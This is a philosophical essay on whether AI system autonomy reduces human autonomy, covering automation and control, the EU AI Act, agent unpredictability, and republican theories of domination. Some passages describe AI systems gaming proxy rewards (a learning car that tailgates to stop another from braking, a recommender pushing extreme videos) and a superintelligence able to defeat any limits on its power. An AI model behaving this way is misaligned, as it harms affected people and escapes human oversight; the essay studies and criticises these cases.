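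Autonomy can be a cause of harm even when the harm also depends on context. A lit match is a cause of a fire, even though the fire also needs oxygen and something to burn. Letting a machine decide without human control helps Sally, who doesn't care how the robot crosses the room, but harms a parent who cares which school her child attends. The machine's autonomy affects both people, and whether it helps or harms them depends on how important the decision is. A system's autonomy can therefore produce harm together with its design and use, so it is often a mistake to choose only one as the source.

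A self-driving car can both increase and reduce its passengers' autonomy. Santoni de Sio and Fossa (2023), in *Designing Driving Automation for Human Autonomy*, hold that more automation may sometimes reduce human autonomy but need not. They distinguish control over driving from the freedom to pursue a good life by getting to work, a doctor or friends. Driving can express a person's values, for example in how much room she leaves a cyclist. A fully automated car takes such decisions away from her, but it also lets people who cannot drive because of a disability travel independently. Sharing control with the car would not help most of them, because they could not take over in an emergency.

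Santoni de Sio and Fossa consider letting passengers set their preferences in advance, such as a minimum distance from cyclists, but doubt that this indirect control would be enough. They also warn that although full automation could benefit disabled people, manufacturers who design for wealthy, able-bodied drivers are unlikely to deliver those benefits.

The self-driving car is a difficult case for Prunkl's view that a system's autonomy does not itself cause harm. Because the car can drive without human supervision, a blind passenger gains freedom, while another passenger loses control over the driving. Anyone who attributes the blind passenger's gain, or Sally's, to system autonomy cannot consistently deny that it can also cause a loss.

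### Separating automation from control

Designers could avoid many of these losses if they could make systems do more without giving people less control. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) argues that they often can. He criticises the widely used ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank proposed in 1978, on which more automation always means less human control. At the lowest level, the computer offers no assistance, and at the highest, it decides everything and ignores the human. Shneiderman instead puts automation and control on separate axes and encourages designers to aim for high levels of both.

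His most detailed example is a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients. Four designs show the possible combinations:

- With low automation and low control, a drip delivers a fixed dose at regular intervals.
- With high automation and low control, a machine sets the dose using body sensors, which cannot measure how much pain the patient feels.
- With low automation and high control, the patient squeezes a trigger for more, and a lock typically prevents another dose for six to ten minutes.
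- With high automation and high control, the patient squeezes the trigger, and the machine uses sensors and machine learning to choose a suitable dose and prevent an overdose.

The last design is attractive because the patient knows when she is in pain and the machine can calculate a safe dose. She can leave the calculation to the machine without giving up anything she wants. Shneiderman also gives everyday examples, such as a lift, where the passenger chooses the floor while the machinery handles the doors and coordinates several lifts.

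Shneiderman also cites the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The aircraft's automated MCAS system relied on a single sensor, and its designers believed it could not fail. Boeing did not describe the system in the manual or train pilots to override it. Telling pilots about it would have given them more control without reducing automation. This supports his claim that human control and automation can vary separately, and the broader view that design and deployment cause much of the harm.

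But the high-automation, high-control design works partly because it assigns different parts of a task to the patient and the machine. *Introducing Human-Centeredness in AI-Assisted Lexicography* (2026), which applies Shneiderman's framework to dictionary-making, recommends balancing automation and control separately for each subtask. A lexicographer might let software draft a definition and then take back control to revise it. Automation and control may both be high over the whole job, but the software is in control during the drafting, so the trade-off reappears within that subtask. Whether that matters depends, as it did for Sally, on how much the lexicographer cares about drafting.

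Another difficulty is that some systems have to act before anyone could intervene. Shneiderman accepts this for airbags, pacemakers and some defensive weapons, and allows them high automation with low control, provided that designers test them extremely carefully. Liu and Xu (2025), who also favour a human-centred approach, think in *Human-controllable AI* that the problem extends to autonomous systems more broadly, because these systems act faster than people can react and make decisions that people often cannot understand, which makes direct supervision impossible. If Liu and Xu are right, Shneiderman's exceptions will become more common as autonomy increases. For high-risk tasks, such as controlling surgical robots, they would restrict AI to a supporting role and leave the final decision to a human. This reduces system autonomy to increase human control, which is the trade-off Shneiderman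 hoped to avoid.

The objection is stronger for autonomy than for automation, two terms that Shneiderman uses almost interchangeably. A phone camera automatically adjusts the focus and exposure and compensates for a shaking hand, but it takes a picture only when someone presses the button. It has a lot of automation but very little autonomy. Many of Shneiderman's best examples are like this. No system can make the same decision both without human control and under close human control, though a person can still control an autonomous system's overall goal, as Sally does. So the axes are independent when people keep the decisions that matter to them and machines take the rest, but they become less independent when an agent also takes decisions that its user wanted to keep.

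A system may also score high on human control without giving that control to its users. Shneiderman hopes for self-driving cars by 2040 that combine high automation with high human control, and he suggests that regional centres, similar to air-traffic control, could manage thousands of cars. People at the centres would then have control, rather than the passengers. A passenger would have no more say over a detour ordered by the centre than over one chosen by the car.

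Shneiderman sets designers the goal of combining high automation with high human control, and he says researchers still need to develop objective measures of both. Until they do, the claim that automation and control can vary independently is supported more by examples than by measurement.

### The dispute over neutral technology

The disagreement about AI resembles an older one about whether technologies are value-neutral. The philosopher Joseph Pitt defends neutrality, arguing that values belong to the people who make and use technologies such as guns, not to the technologies themselves. Langdon Winner argued in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980) that political effects can be built into a technology's design. His best-known example is a set of low bridges on Long Island, which he said kept buses, and therefore many poor and Black New Yorkers, away from the beaches. Historians have since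 disputed the story.

Prunkl blames design as well as use, so her position does not require technology to be neutral. Her view is close to what van de Poel, Abou Eddahab-Burke and colleagues (2025) mean in *Design for Human Autonomy* when they call technology "value-laden". If a developer optimises a feed to keep people scrolling, its effect on their authenticity is part of the product before anybody opens the app. A person could accept that technology is value-laden and still deny that autonomous systems must reduce human autonomy.

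Winner also distinguished technologies that require a particular social arrangement, as an atomic bomb requires a strict chain of command, from those that are only strongly compatible with one. System autonomy would belong to the first group if it necessarily reduced human autonomy, and to the second if it only tended to.

### Regulating uses or regulating autonomy

If harm depends mainly on design and use, lawmakers have reason to regulate what systems do to people and where, instead of setting a general limit on the systems' autonomy. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) largely takes this approach. Since February 2025, it has banned practices including manipulative or deceptive techniques and emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, with some exceptions. The ban on manipulation protects authenticity, and it applies even if a company has an employee approve each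 manipulative message.

The Act also imposes duties on systems it classifies as "high-risk", mainly by their use. Amendments that entered into force in July 2026 delayed these duties, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and the administration of justice, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

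Prunkl's loan software falls under credit assessment. The list also covers systems that evaluate emergency calls or dispatch ambulances, so Corti would probably count as high-risk whether it advised the operator or made the decision itself. A woman's use of a calendar agent to run her own week is not on the list. If her employer used the same agent to manage its staff, the agent might count as high-risk, even though it would be no more autonomous.

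The EU AI Act nevertheless refers to autonomy in Article 3, which defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". This helps determine which systems the law covers, but a chatbot that only answers questions and an agent that works unattended for a week can both meet the definition. Autonomy matters more directly for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products. Annex XIII includes a model's level of autonomy among the criteria for deciding whether it poses a "systemic risk" and should carry extra duties, along with others such as its size and the computing power used to train it.

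Regulators have a good reason to treat general-purpose models differently. They can list credit scoring as a risky use because a bank knows that it is scoring credit. But the developer of a general-purpose model may not know whether customers will use it to plan holidays or to screen job applicants, so a regulator who wants to act before customers use it has to look at the model's own properties.

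A regulator can consider a system's autonomy without assuming that it inherently reduces human autonomy. Speed limits are reasonable even though most fast journeys injure nobody, because speed increases the risk on average. If more autonomous systems tend to reduce human autonomy, high autonomy could justify extra scrutiny in the same way. But police can measure a car's speed with a radar gun, while researchers still disagree about how to measure a system's autonomy.

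## Unpredictability as a problem for human agency

Prunkl lists unpredictability, along with use and context, as a source of risk to human autonomy, but unpredictability seems to be a property of the system itself. If it is, the claim that harm depends wholly on deployment context is false. Prunkl can still deny that a system's autonomy causes the harm if some systems merely happen to be both autonomous and unpredictable. But if a system is unpredictable because it acts without human control, its autonomy causes part of the harm.

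### Tools and agents

Prunkl has since separated the risks of AI as a tool from the risks of AI in an agential role. A system is a tool when a person or institution has already decided what it should do. Her example of a tool comes from an experiment published in 2014 by Kramer and colleagues, who changed the mix of posts in Facebook users' feeds. People who saw mostly negative posts from their friends then wrote more negative posts themselves, without knowing they were in an experiment. The software let the researchers manipulate people on a large scale, but the researchers had chosen the method. A system has an agential role when it finds its own means to a goal, including means that nobody had in mind.

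Her example of the agential role comes from *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017), which describes two self-driving cars on a road too narrow for overtaking. Both cars learn by trial and error, with a reward for arriving quickly and a penalty for getting too close to the car in front. Adam, in the first car, often brakes for safety, which also slows down Bob's car behind him. But when Bob's car is very close, Adam doesn't dare to brake, because Bob's car might hit his. Bob's car therefore arrives sooner by staying close, despite the small penalty, and over many journeys it learns to do so. When it snows, Adam can't slow down for the bends because Bob's car is too close behind.

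Adam has lost a real option, and with it some agency, because of how Bob's car behaves, even though nobody told it to intimidate him. Adam's brakes work, and as El Mhamdi and colleagues point out, his own car is strictly speaking still fully under control. A rule about the purposes of self-driving cars would not have helped him, since taking Bob home quickly is a good purpose. Prunkl infers that risks of this kind call for technical safety work as well as limits on use.

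The case is hypothetical, and El Mhamdi and colleagues offer a remedy. If the cars can detect when a human has intervened, the learning algorithm can discard the data from those moments. Adam's braking then no longer counts against Bob's car, so staying close brings it no benefit. Because this remedy is a change of design, someone who blames design and use can cite the case as support. But engineers could make the change only after someone had thought of the problem.

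YouTube's recommendation algorithm is a less clear-cut example. The company wanted to suggest relevant videos but could not measure relevance directly, so it used the time people spent on the platform as a substitute. According to the 2018 press report that Prunkl relies on, the algorithm gradually led viewers towards more extreme and conspiratorial videos, though researchers have since disagreed about how often this happened. The programmers had not chosen that content, so the algorithm itself found this way of increasing viewing time. But Prunkl adds that the company tolerated the result, which served its commercial interest, and to that extent the algorithm was still a tool. The two roles she distinguishes can therefore overlap, and the balance between them can shift over time. Extreme recommendations may surprise a company in the first month, but if it knows about them and is still running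 the algorithm a year later, it has chosen them.

### Whether autonomy brings unpredictability

Unpredictability and autonomy can each occur without the other. Nobody can tell how a pair of dice will land, but dice are not autonomous, because they do nothing until somebody throws them. A simple autopilot that holds an aircraft's height and heading can work for hours without anyone touching it, yet every pilot knows what it will do.

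One can still argue that autonomy and unpredictability go together in practice, because people give a system discretion when they can't list the right actions beforehand. If the woman with the calendar agent wanted to decline every meeting before nine, she could write a rule for a simple filter to apply. But she wants to accept the invitations that matter, and she can't write a rule for that because she doesn't know who will write to her or why. The agent is useful because it can answer letters she didn't foresee, but this means she can't foresee its answers either. On this argument, the autopilot is predictable only because its job is so narrow.

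The argument conflates two kinds of ignorance. In January, the woman doesn't know what her agent will do in March, because she doesn't know which invitations will arrive. She may still know what it would do with any particular invitation, just as someone who has worked with a good secretary for years can usually guess which letters he would pass on. She has more reason to worry if she can read the invitation and still can't guess the agent's answer, or if the agent would accept it on Monday and decline it on Tuesday. Discretion requires only that she not know which invitations will arrive.

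It might be true of the systems people actually build, though. Tallam (2025) states in *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* that more adaptable systems are harder to predict, but offers no measurements. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured something close to this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline customer-service tasks. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the provider allowed it, they turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's output, leaving only minor sources of variation such as rounding in the hardware.

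They score the consistency of an agent's results on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60% of their attempts. One always succeeds at the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails at the other 40, so its average score is 1. The other succeeds in 60% of its attempts at each task, so it scores 0.04. A user can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but she can't predict which tasks the second will complete, only that it succeeds 60% of the time.

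All 15 models had low consistency on this measure. Over two years, accuracy rose substantially, but an overall reliability score improved only a little, with moderate gains on the airline tasks and hardly any on GAIA. Agents mostly took the same types of action from one run to the next, but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a task.

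That gives the argument from discretion some support, since a system with more possible routes seems harder to predict. But it links unpredictability to capability, which Feng and colleagues separate from autonomy. Every model worked under the same arrangement on each set of tasks, so the results cannot show what happens when the same model gets more or less supervision.

Autonomous agents also tend to take on longer jobs, and there is some evidence that models' errors become less consistent the longer they work. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) split a model's errors into bias, which is the same from one attempt to the next, and variance, which is not. If the right answer is C, a model that always answers B shows bias, while one that switches between A, B and D shows variance. They tested models on science questions, programming tasks and safety tests, usually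 with at least 30 attempts per question. The longer the models reasoned, or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Even on the same question, a model's longer attempts varied more than its shorter ones, although both were about equally accurate.

The main models tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, date from 2025, and newer ones have overtaken them. The finding also concerns the share of mistakes that comes from variance, which can rise even as a model makes fewer mistakes of every kind. So it does not mean that people who use agents for longer jobs will always get more surprises, but it does suggest that experience will help them less in anticipating surprises.

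Autonomy can also matter when it doesn't make a system less predictable. Rabanser and colleagues recommend requiring agents to be more reliable the more autonomous they are. A programmer can throw away an odd suggestion from a coding assistant, but a customer-service agent's answer takes effect at once. In their example, an agent that succeeds at 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. It fails equally often in both roles, but a person is there to catch the failures only when it works as an assistant.

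### Harm when nothing goes wrong

An unpredictable system can damage a person's agency even when it makes no mistakes, though this is less obvious than the harm its mistakes can do.

The philosopher Michael Bratman describes people as planning agents in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). They have too little time to think everything through when they act, so they settle some matters early and build later decisions on them. Once the woman has decided to spend Thursday with her mother, she can book a train, tell her mother to expect her, and stop thinking about what else to do that day. All of this depends on Thursday staying free. If she can't tell whether her agent will fill it, she buys a more expensive flexible ticket, tells her mother "probably", and checks her calendar every evening. Even if the agent leaves Thursday free and makes no mistake, she has lost money and time,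 and she couldn't give her mother a definite answer.

People can plan without certainty, for example by allowing extra time for a train that is late one day in ten. The woman needs a fair idea of the odds, and preferably a warning about doubtful cases. Rabanser and colleagues tested for both by asking agents how confident they were after each task. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed about 80% of the time. Their ability to give failures lower confidence than successes generally improved on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, and in some of the newest models it got worse. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every booking and gets 80% of them right is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell from those reports which bookings to check.

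Joseph Raz made a related argument about the state in *The Rule of Law and Its Virtue* (1977). He thought laws should be public, clear, stable and prospective, so that people can foresee how officials will use their power and plan their lives accordingly. The state can fail them by leaving them uncertain or by disappointing expectations it has encouraged. In both cases, it does not treat them as people who can plan their own future.

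Lending software can fail people in the same way. Suppose an applicant learns that a bank's software favours people with a 10% deposit, so she saves for two years to have one. Meanwhile the bank retrains the software, which now gives more weight to how long applicants have held their jobs. She may be lucky and get the loan anyway, but her saving won't have helped.

Because Raz was concerned with power over people, his argument applies much more to banks, employers and public authorities than to a calendar agent that its user can dismiss. It also applies to human decision-makers. A loan officer who decides according to his mood fails Raz's test. If a bank replaced him with software that applied a published, stable rule to everybody, the software would pass, however little supervision it had. The change would increase system autonomy and make it easier for applicants to plan.

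People also need to be able to challenge decisions after they are made. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people subject to an institution's decisions need to be able to defend their interests by adapting to its rules and contesting its mistakes. To do this, they need to know how it makes decisions. The surgeon whose loan application was missing a zero could quickly get the bank to correct the error if she learned that her income was the reason for the refusal.

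Someone may correctly predict that a bank will refuse everyone on her street without being able to explain why. It is also possible to understand a lottery perfectly and still be unable to predict the winner. An inconsistent system makes both explanation and prediction difficult. Rabanser and colleagues imagine an airline's agent that approves the same refund request in three attempts out of five. A customer who is refused can't find the reason in the details of her case, because an identical case would probably have succeeded. She could object to the inconsistency itself, but she sees only one of the five attempts.

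### Ten delegated steps

People often delegate a series of actions, and a small uncertainty about each can become a large uncertainty about the plan. Suppose the woman asks her agent to arrange a family weekend. This takes ten steps, such as agreeing a date with her brother, booking the trains and a hotel, and moving two meetings. If each step has a 95% chance of going as she expects, independently of the others, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. At 99% per step, it is about 90%. For the whole plan to have a 99% chance, each step would need about 99.9%.

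An unexpected result isn't necessarily bad. The agent may find a nicer hotel than the one the user had in mind, but she can't tell her brother where to meet her until she has checked which hotel it chose.

An undo option changes the result considerably. Under the table's assumptions, when she notices a surprise in a step she can undo, the agent repeats that step once, with the same chance as before of doing what she expects.

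| | 95% per step | 99% per step |
|---|---|---|
| She can undo nothing | 60% | 90% |
| She can undo any step, but notices only half of the surprises | 77% | 95% |
| She notices every surprise, but cannot undo three of the ten steps | 84% | 97% |
| She notices every surprise and can undo any step | 98% | 99.9% |

The less reliable agent with a full undo option is more likely to carry out the whole plan as expected than the more reliable agent without one. But the user has to notice a surprise in time to undo it, and some actions are hard to undo, such as paying for a non-refundable ticket or writing to an estranged brother. If the agent asked for approval before the three steps like these, the user would be protected as well as she would be by an undo option, provided that she reads what she approves. The agent could then carry out the other seven steps without asking.

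Repeating a step helps only if the agent might act differently the next time. Hägele and colleagues observe that a new attempt often fixes a model's failure, as one would expect when the error comes from variance. The errors that are hardest to foresee are thus often the easiest to fix by trying again, though consistent errors are easier to plan around. An agent that always takes "next Friday" to mean this Friday will book the same wrong train again, but its user can learn to write the date in full.

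The calculation also assumes that the steps are independent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied a similar model to results from METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete. His model assumes that an agent must succeed at every one of a task's many parts and runs the same risk of failure in each minute of work, measured by the time a human would need. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. The results fitted this model fairly well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an AI system from early 2025, succeeded half the time at tasks of 59 minutes. From that figure, the model predicts 80% success at tasks of 19 minutes, and the actual length was 15 minutes.

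Ord later changed his mind, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the risk of failure probably falls as an agent gets further into a task. Zhao (2026) objects in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's success curves can't show this, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. If half of all tasks carried a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%, the average success rate would be 63% for ten-minute tasks and 47% for twenty-minute tasks. A single constant risk that gave the same 63% at ten minutes would give only 39% at twenty. The risk therefore seems to fall with time, although it stays the same within each task.

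Running each task several times helps tell these explanations apart. On METR's older set of tasks, Zhao finds evidence against the idea that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on, for five frontier models and under assumptions that can't be checked against the data. On the newer set, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. So it is still unclear whether an agent is more or less likely to go wrong at step ten than at step one.

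Whether errors cluster matters more to the woman planning her weekend. If each step goes as expected 95% of the time, the chance that all ten do can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all the errors fall in the same 5% of plans, and 50% if no plan contains more than one.

The evidence suggests that errors cluster somewhat. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that a model's earlier errors make later ones more likely. Based on a manual analysis, it estimates that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures on three sets of agent tasks resembled this pattern, but acknowledges that judging which steps were correct is subjective. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes tests in which models ran a simulated vending-machine business. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which its performance broke down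 and rarely recovered. The survey treats independent errors as a useful baseline rather than an established law, and concludes that researchers can't yet reliably predict what triggers a collapse.

If the agent's errors were clustered, more of the woman's weekends would go exactly as planned. But when one went wrong, the agent might book a hotel in the wrong town, send her brother the address and move her meetings to fit the longer journey. Undoing all of that would take much more work than repeating one step.

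### Other people, outcomes and observers

Unpredictability alone does not destroy agency. Human assistants surprise their employers too, and nobody thinks that people lose their autonomy by living among others. But people make themselves more predictable to one another by making promises, explaining themselves and remembering past complaints. Institutions demand more of people who hold power. Judges, for example, have to follow precedent and give reasons. Raz was writing about human officials. The comparison with people is therefore a reason to demand something similar of autonomous systems that hold power, and the worry about them remains.

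The comparison can also favour the machine, since people are often unreliable. In METR's data, people succeeded at only about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. On longer tasks, their success rate fell more slowly than it would if the risk of failure stayed constant throughout a task. It was still above 20% for twelve-hour tasks, where a constant risk would give about 6%. Ord suggests that people may be better at correcting their earlier mistakes, but he warns that pooling results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

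Another reply is that outcomes can be predictable even when the means are not. A taxi passenger may not know which streets the driver will take but can still count on reaching the station. Sally doesn't know how her robot will cross the room, but she can plan on having tea. This is a good answer to the argument from planning when a person's plans depend only on the outcome. Rabanser and colleagues add that variety can be useful. An agent that tries several routes may get past an obstacle, and a brainstorming tool that always produced the same ideas would be a poor tool.

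The answer doesn't help other people who are affected by the means. Bob could count on getting home quickly, but Adam had to deal with how Bob's car did it. Varying means can also cause trouble for the user. Rabanser and colleagues note that when an agent performs the same actions in a different order each time, its work becomes harder to review or reverse, even if the result is correct. For example, a user may not care how her agent arranges her weekend until she needs to cancel the plans.

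How unpredictable a system is also depends on who is trying to predict it. Tallam describes MCAS, the automated system involved in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, as a static, rule-based system that pushed the nose down when its sensor indicated that the aircraft was pitching up too far, and that could do so repeatedly. An engineer who knew the rules could have worked out what would happen if the sensor failed. Before the first crash, pilots could not, because Boeing had left the system out of their manuals. This was a failure of deployment, and better training and a fuller manual would have made the same software more predictable. So unpredictability, which Prunkl lists alongside use and context, is partly a feature of the context.

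Better documentation can only partly solve the problem of unpredictability. When an agent gives different results on five identical attempts, or a run fails for reasons that no researcher can identify, the developer doesn't know what to document. As long as nobody can predict such behavior, that part of the problem belongs to the system itself, which counts against the claim that harm depends wholly on deployment context.

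Prunkl's claim that autonomy itself does not do the harm is better supported. Developers have made agents better calibrated without supervising them more closely, so a system can become more predictable in one respect and remain just as autonomous. The tendency claim also gains some support, because people give their most autonomous agents long, open-ended jobs that may be unsupervised and where errors seem to be more erratic.

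Predictability would not have been enough for Adam, either. After a few journeys, he knows exactly what Bob's car will do, and he doesn't brake because he knows it. Similarly, Raz accepted that a government can publish clear and stable laws, apply them exactly as written, and still use them to oppress people.

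## Whether uncontrolled power makes people unfree even if it is never used

Republican philosophers, named after the Roman republic rather than any modern party, regard a slave as unfree even if his owner is so kind and predictable that the slave can plan his day as well as a free man can. He is unfree because he does as he likes only while his owner allows it. *Just freedom*, an article in the British magazine Prospect about Philip Pettit, the best-known of these philosophers, retells his example of Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. Her husband Torvald has tremendous power over her but denies her nothing. Nora is free if freedom means that nobody interferes, as Isaiah Berlin thought, but Pettit thinks she is not. If he is right, and if the same holds for machines, an AI system could make people less free without ever doing anything to them.

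### Pettit's three conditions

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit held that a person or group dominates someone to the extent that it meets three conditions:

1. It is able to interfere with her.
2. Its power to do so is arbitrary.
3. That power covers at least some of the choices open to her.

In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), Pettit counts four things as interference: removing an option, replacing it with another (usually more burdensome) option, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Running it over removes the option of riding it. Slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding it after a repair, and convincing a gullible owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents the option.

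A landlord's power over his tenants is "arbitrary" in this sense if nothing forces him to take account of what they consider their interests to be, even if he never acts randomly or cruelly and thinks carefully before he evicts anyone. Pettit later preferred the word "uncontrolled", which makes it clearer that he is describing the power, not condemning it.

This condition allows a free person to live under laws. A tax office interferes with people all the time, but in a well-run democracy they can contest its decisions in the courts, in the press or on the streets. They will often lose. Pettit asks only that a woman who learns that the state will build a prison behind her house have good reason to blame bad luck rather than officials' ill will. On the third condition, he cares most about what he calls basic liberties, such as choosing where to live, whom to associate with and how to run one's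 own affairs.

Nobody can be perfectly secure against everyone else, so Pettit needs a standard for how much security is enough. His "eyeball test" is that people should be able to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference based on the other's power to interfere. The test depends on whether people have good reason for fear, whether or not they feel it. A timid man who fears a harmless neighbour is still free in this respect, while a woman whom somebody could have ruined was unfree even if she found out only years later.

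Freedom from domination is not quite the same as human autonomy, though. Nora may act on her own values every day. Whether Torvald's unused power reduces her human agency depends on whether an option counts as real when someone else could close it at will. Oshana's account of autonomy, which includes a social condition, implies that such an option is not real. Frankfurt's account concerns only how a person's desires fit together, so on that account Torvald's power makes no difference until it changes what Nora wants or does. An argument that domination reduces human autonomy therefore needs a further premise, which many philosophers would reject.

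### The pets of kind owners

In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky said of a future in which computers had taken control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Much later work on superintelligence, meaning a machine that greatly outperforms people at virtually everything, has tried to make a good outcome more likely by making the machine friendly. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, applies Pettit's conditions to that project. He assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligence is possible, and concludes that even a friendly one would enslave humanity because it could interfere in people's choices at will.

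Sparrow argues that a machine with power over people would be a dictator, even if it were benevolent and interfered only when this was good for them. Its kindness would affect how it used its power, but people would keep their freedom of action only as long as the machine chose to let them.

Because people can clearly use AI as a tool for their own ends, Sparrow takes more seriously the suggestion that the machine could ask people what they want and carry it out, as a civil service carries out laws. But he thinks that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". A government must listen to its citizens, and it must be unable to continue if they remain unconvinced, which in the last resort means that they can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence generally assume that such a machine could defeat any attempt to limit its power. If they are right, people could not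 force it to keep consulting them.

The remaining option is to make an AI system permanently friendly. Sparrow argues that a machine guaranteed never to want to harm people would still dominate them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. A machine that could not act against their interests would not dominate them, but he doubts that anyone could build one, and he wonders whether something that cannot form certain desires would be an agent at all. Making a machine's motives permanent would also lock in any mistakes in its idea of what is good for people.

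The difference between "never will" and "cannot" is small here, and Pettit distinguishes them slightly differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that self-restraint does not reduce domination, but he makes an exception for an inner obstacle that disables someone as a deep-seated neurosis would. A limit that people had installed and the machine could not remove seems closer to such an obstacle than to self-restraint. Sparrow's practical worries are more convincing, especially the last one, that people would have no way to contest the machine's fixed idea of their interests if it were wrong.

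Frank Lovett, another republican, once held that power is not arbitrary if effective and publicly known rules reliably constrain it, whoever wrote them. On that view, a superintelligence bound by published rules would not dominate anyone. But Lovett accepted that even apartheid might then have stopped being domination if officials had strictly followed its rules, though it would still have been oppressive. The definition is simple, but this implication is a serious drawback for anyone who wants to know whether people are free.

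Sparrow also thinks that humanity would fail the eyeball test. People would have reason to pander to the machine, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them, and worrying about its reaction would make it harder to plan. He treats these as signs of domination, but thinks the domination would exist even if everyone felt relaxed. He concludes that people who believe superintelligence is a risk should reconsider AI research itself, instead of trying to make a superintelligence friendly.

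### The same argument applied to God

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, lays out Sparrow's reasoning in steps. People should want to be free, so they should not want anything to dominate them. A friendly superintelligence would dominate them, so they should not want one to exist. Luck then replaces the superintelligence with God as the philosopher Richard Swinburne conceives him, an all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free being whose perfect goodness follows from his other properties.

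Everything Sparrow says about the machine seems to apply to God too. God's goodness does not give anyone else control over his power. He might consult people before sending a flood, but they couldn't remove him if they disliked his decision, and nobody could face him as an equal. God is also unable to want anything immoral, yet philosophers of religion do not usually conclude that he isn't an agent, which weakens Sparrow's doubt that machines with built-in limits are agents. Anyone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore hope that God does not exist, even if he would never intervene in the world.

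This is awkward only for people who hope that he does, and a convinced republican might accept it. Someone else might answer that God is good by definition, whereas a machine's friendliness is engineered and could fail. That is a sensible reason to fear the machine more, but it concerns how likely abuse is. Sparrow's complaint is supposed to hold however unlikely abuse is, so he can't use this reason to reject the comparison with God.

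Luck responds by denying that people should want to be completely free. He describes two futures in which humanity builds a friendly superintelligence, becomes decadent through the technology it provides, and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In the first, the superintelligence cannot act against human interests, and people go on to destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the second, it can act against those interests, and it stops people from doing this. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, although the superintelligence dominates humanity in it. He concludes that people should want "optimal" freedom, which is as much freedom as they can have alongside a power that would interfere only when it was right to do so.

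Luck draws support from the philosopher Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should keep some uncontrolled power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive the children of care and intimacy. Luck adds that interfering has drawbacks even when it prevents a wrong, so it is worth stopping a parent from burning a child with a cigarette, but not from scolding the child a little too harshly.

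Luck agrees with Sparrow that people would lose this freedom, but argues that the loss might be worth bearing. His examples give only limited support to that argument. Stopping an interstellar massacre requires somebody to have power over humanity, but not power that nobody can check, and an alliance of the threatened civilisations might do it as well. Gheaus wants the *least* dominating way of raising children, and their domination ends when they grow up. Luck does not claim that adults resemble children in the relevant way. He also says he isn't particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. If it were not, people would find out too late to do anything about it.

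### Machines and the people behind them

For republicans, domination is a relation between agents, so it matters whether an AI system is one. Bad weather can ruin people's plans, but it doesn't dominate them. Pettit now describes an agent as a system that can reliably achieve a goal as circumstances vary, guided by its representations of its surroundings. Taken literally, this might include a thermostat. But a thermostat doesn't know that it has any power, and Pettit requires a dominator to know this, on the grounds that someone who doesn't know he could interfere is not in fact able to.

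An AI agent with access to a woman's bank account is harder to classify. If she asks, it can probably list what the access allows it to do, and it can take this into account when it plans. Philosophers disagree about whether that is knowledge. In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2024) proposes asking whether there are good explanatory reasons to treat the system as an intentional agent that can choose between alternatives. This test does not depend on looking inside the machine or on whether the system is unpredictable. Some AI agents might already pass it, if the easiest way to explain what they do is to say what they are trying to achieve.

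The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes warehouses and delivery firms where algorithms assign work and cut the hours of workers who fall behind, or dismiss them, and where workers typically cannot contest these decisions. Some theorists think such a system dominates workers even though no one is dominating them. Republican theorists usually reply that the owner dominates the workers through the algorithm. *Digital Domination* (2025) attributes the power to both algorithms and the corporations that develop them. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) goes further, arguing that certain advanced AI systems no longer function solely as instruments.

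For the warehouse, the usual reply seems right. The owner can change the targets at any time and the workers can't, so the workers know whom to complain to. Treating the algorithm as the master would excuse the owner too easily, much as the committee at Chiodo's university could blame its software for mistakes.

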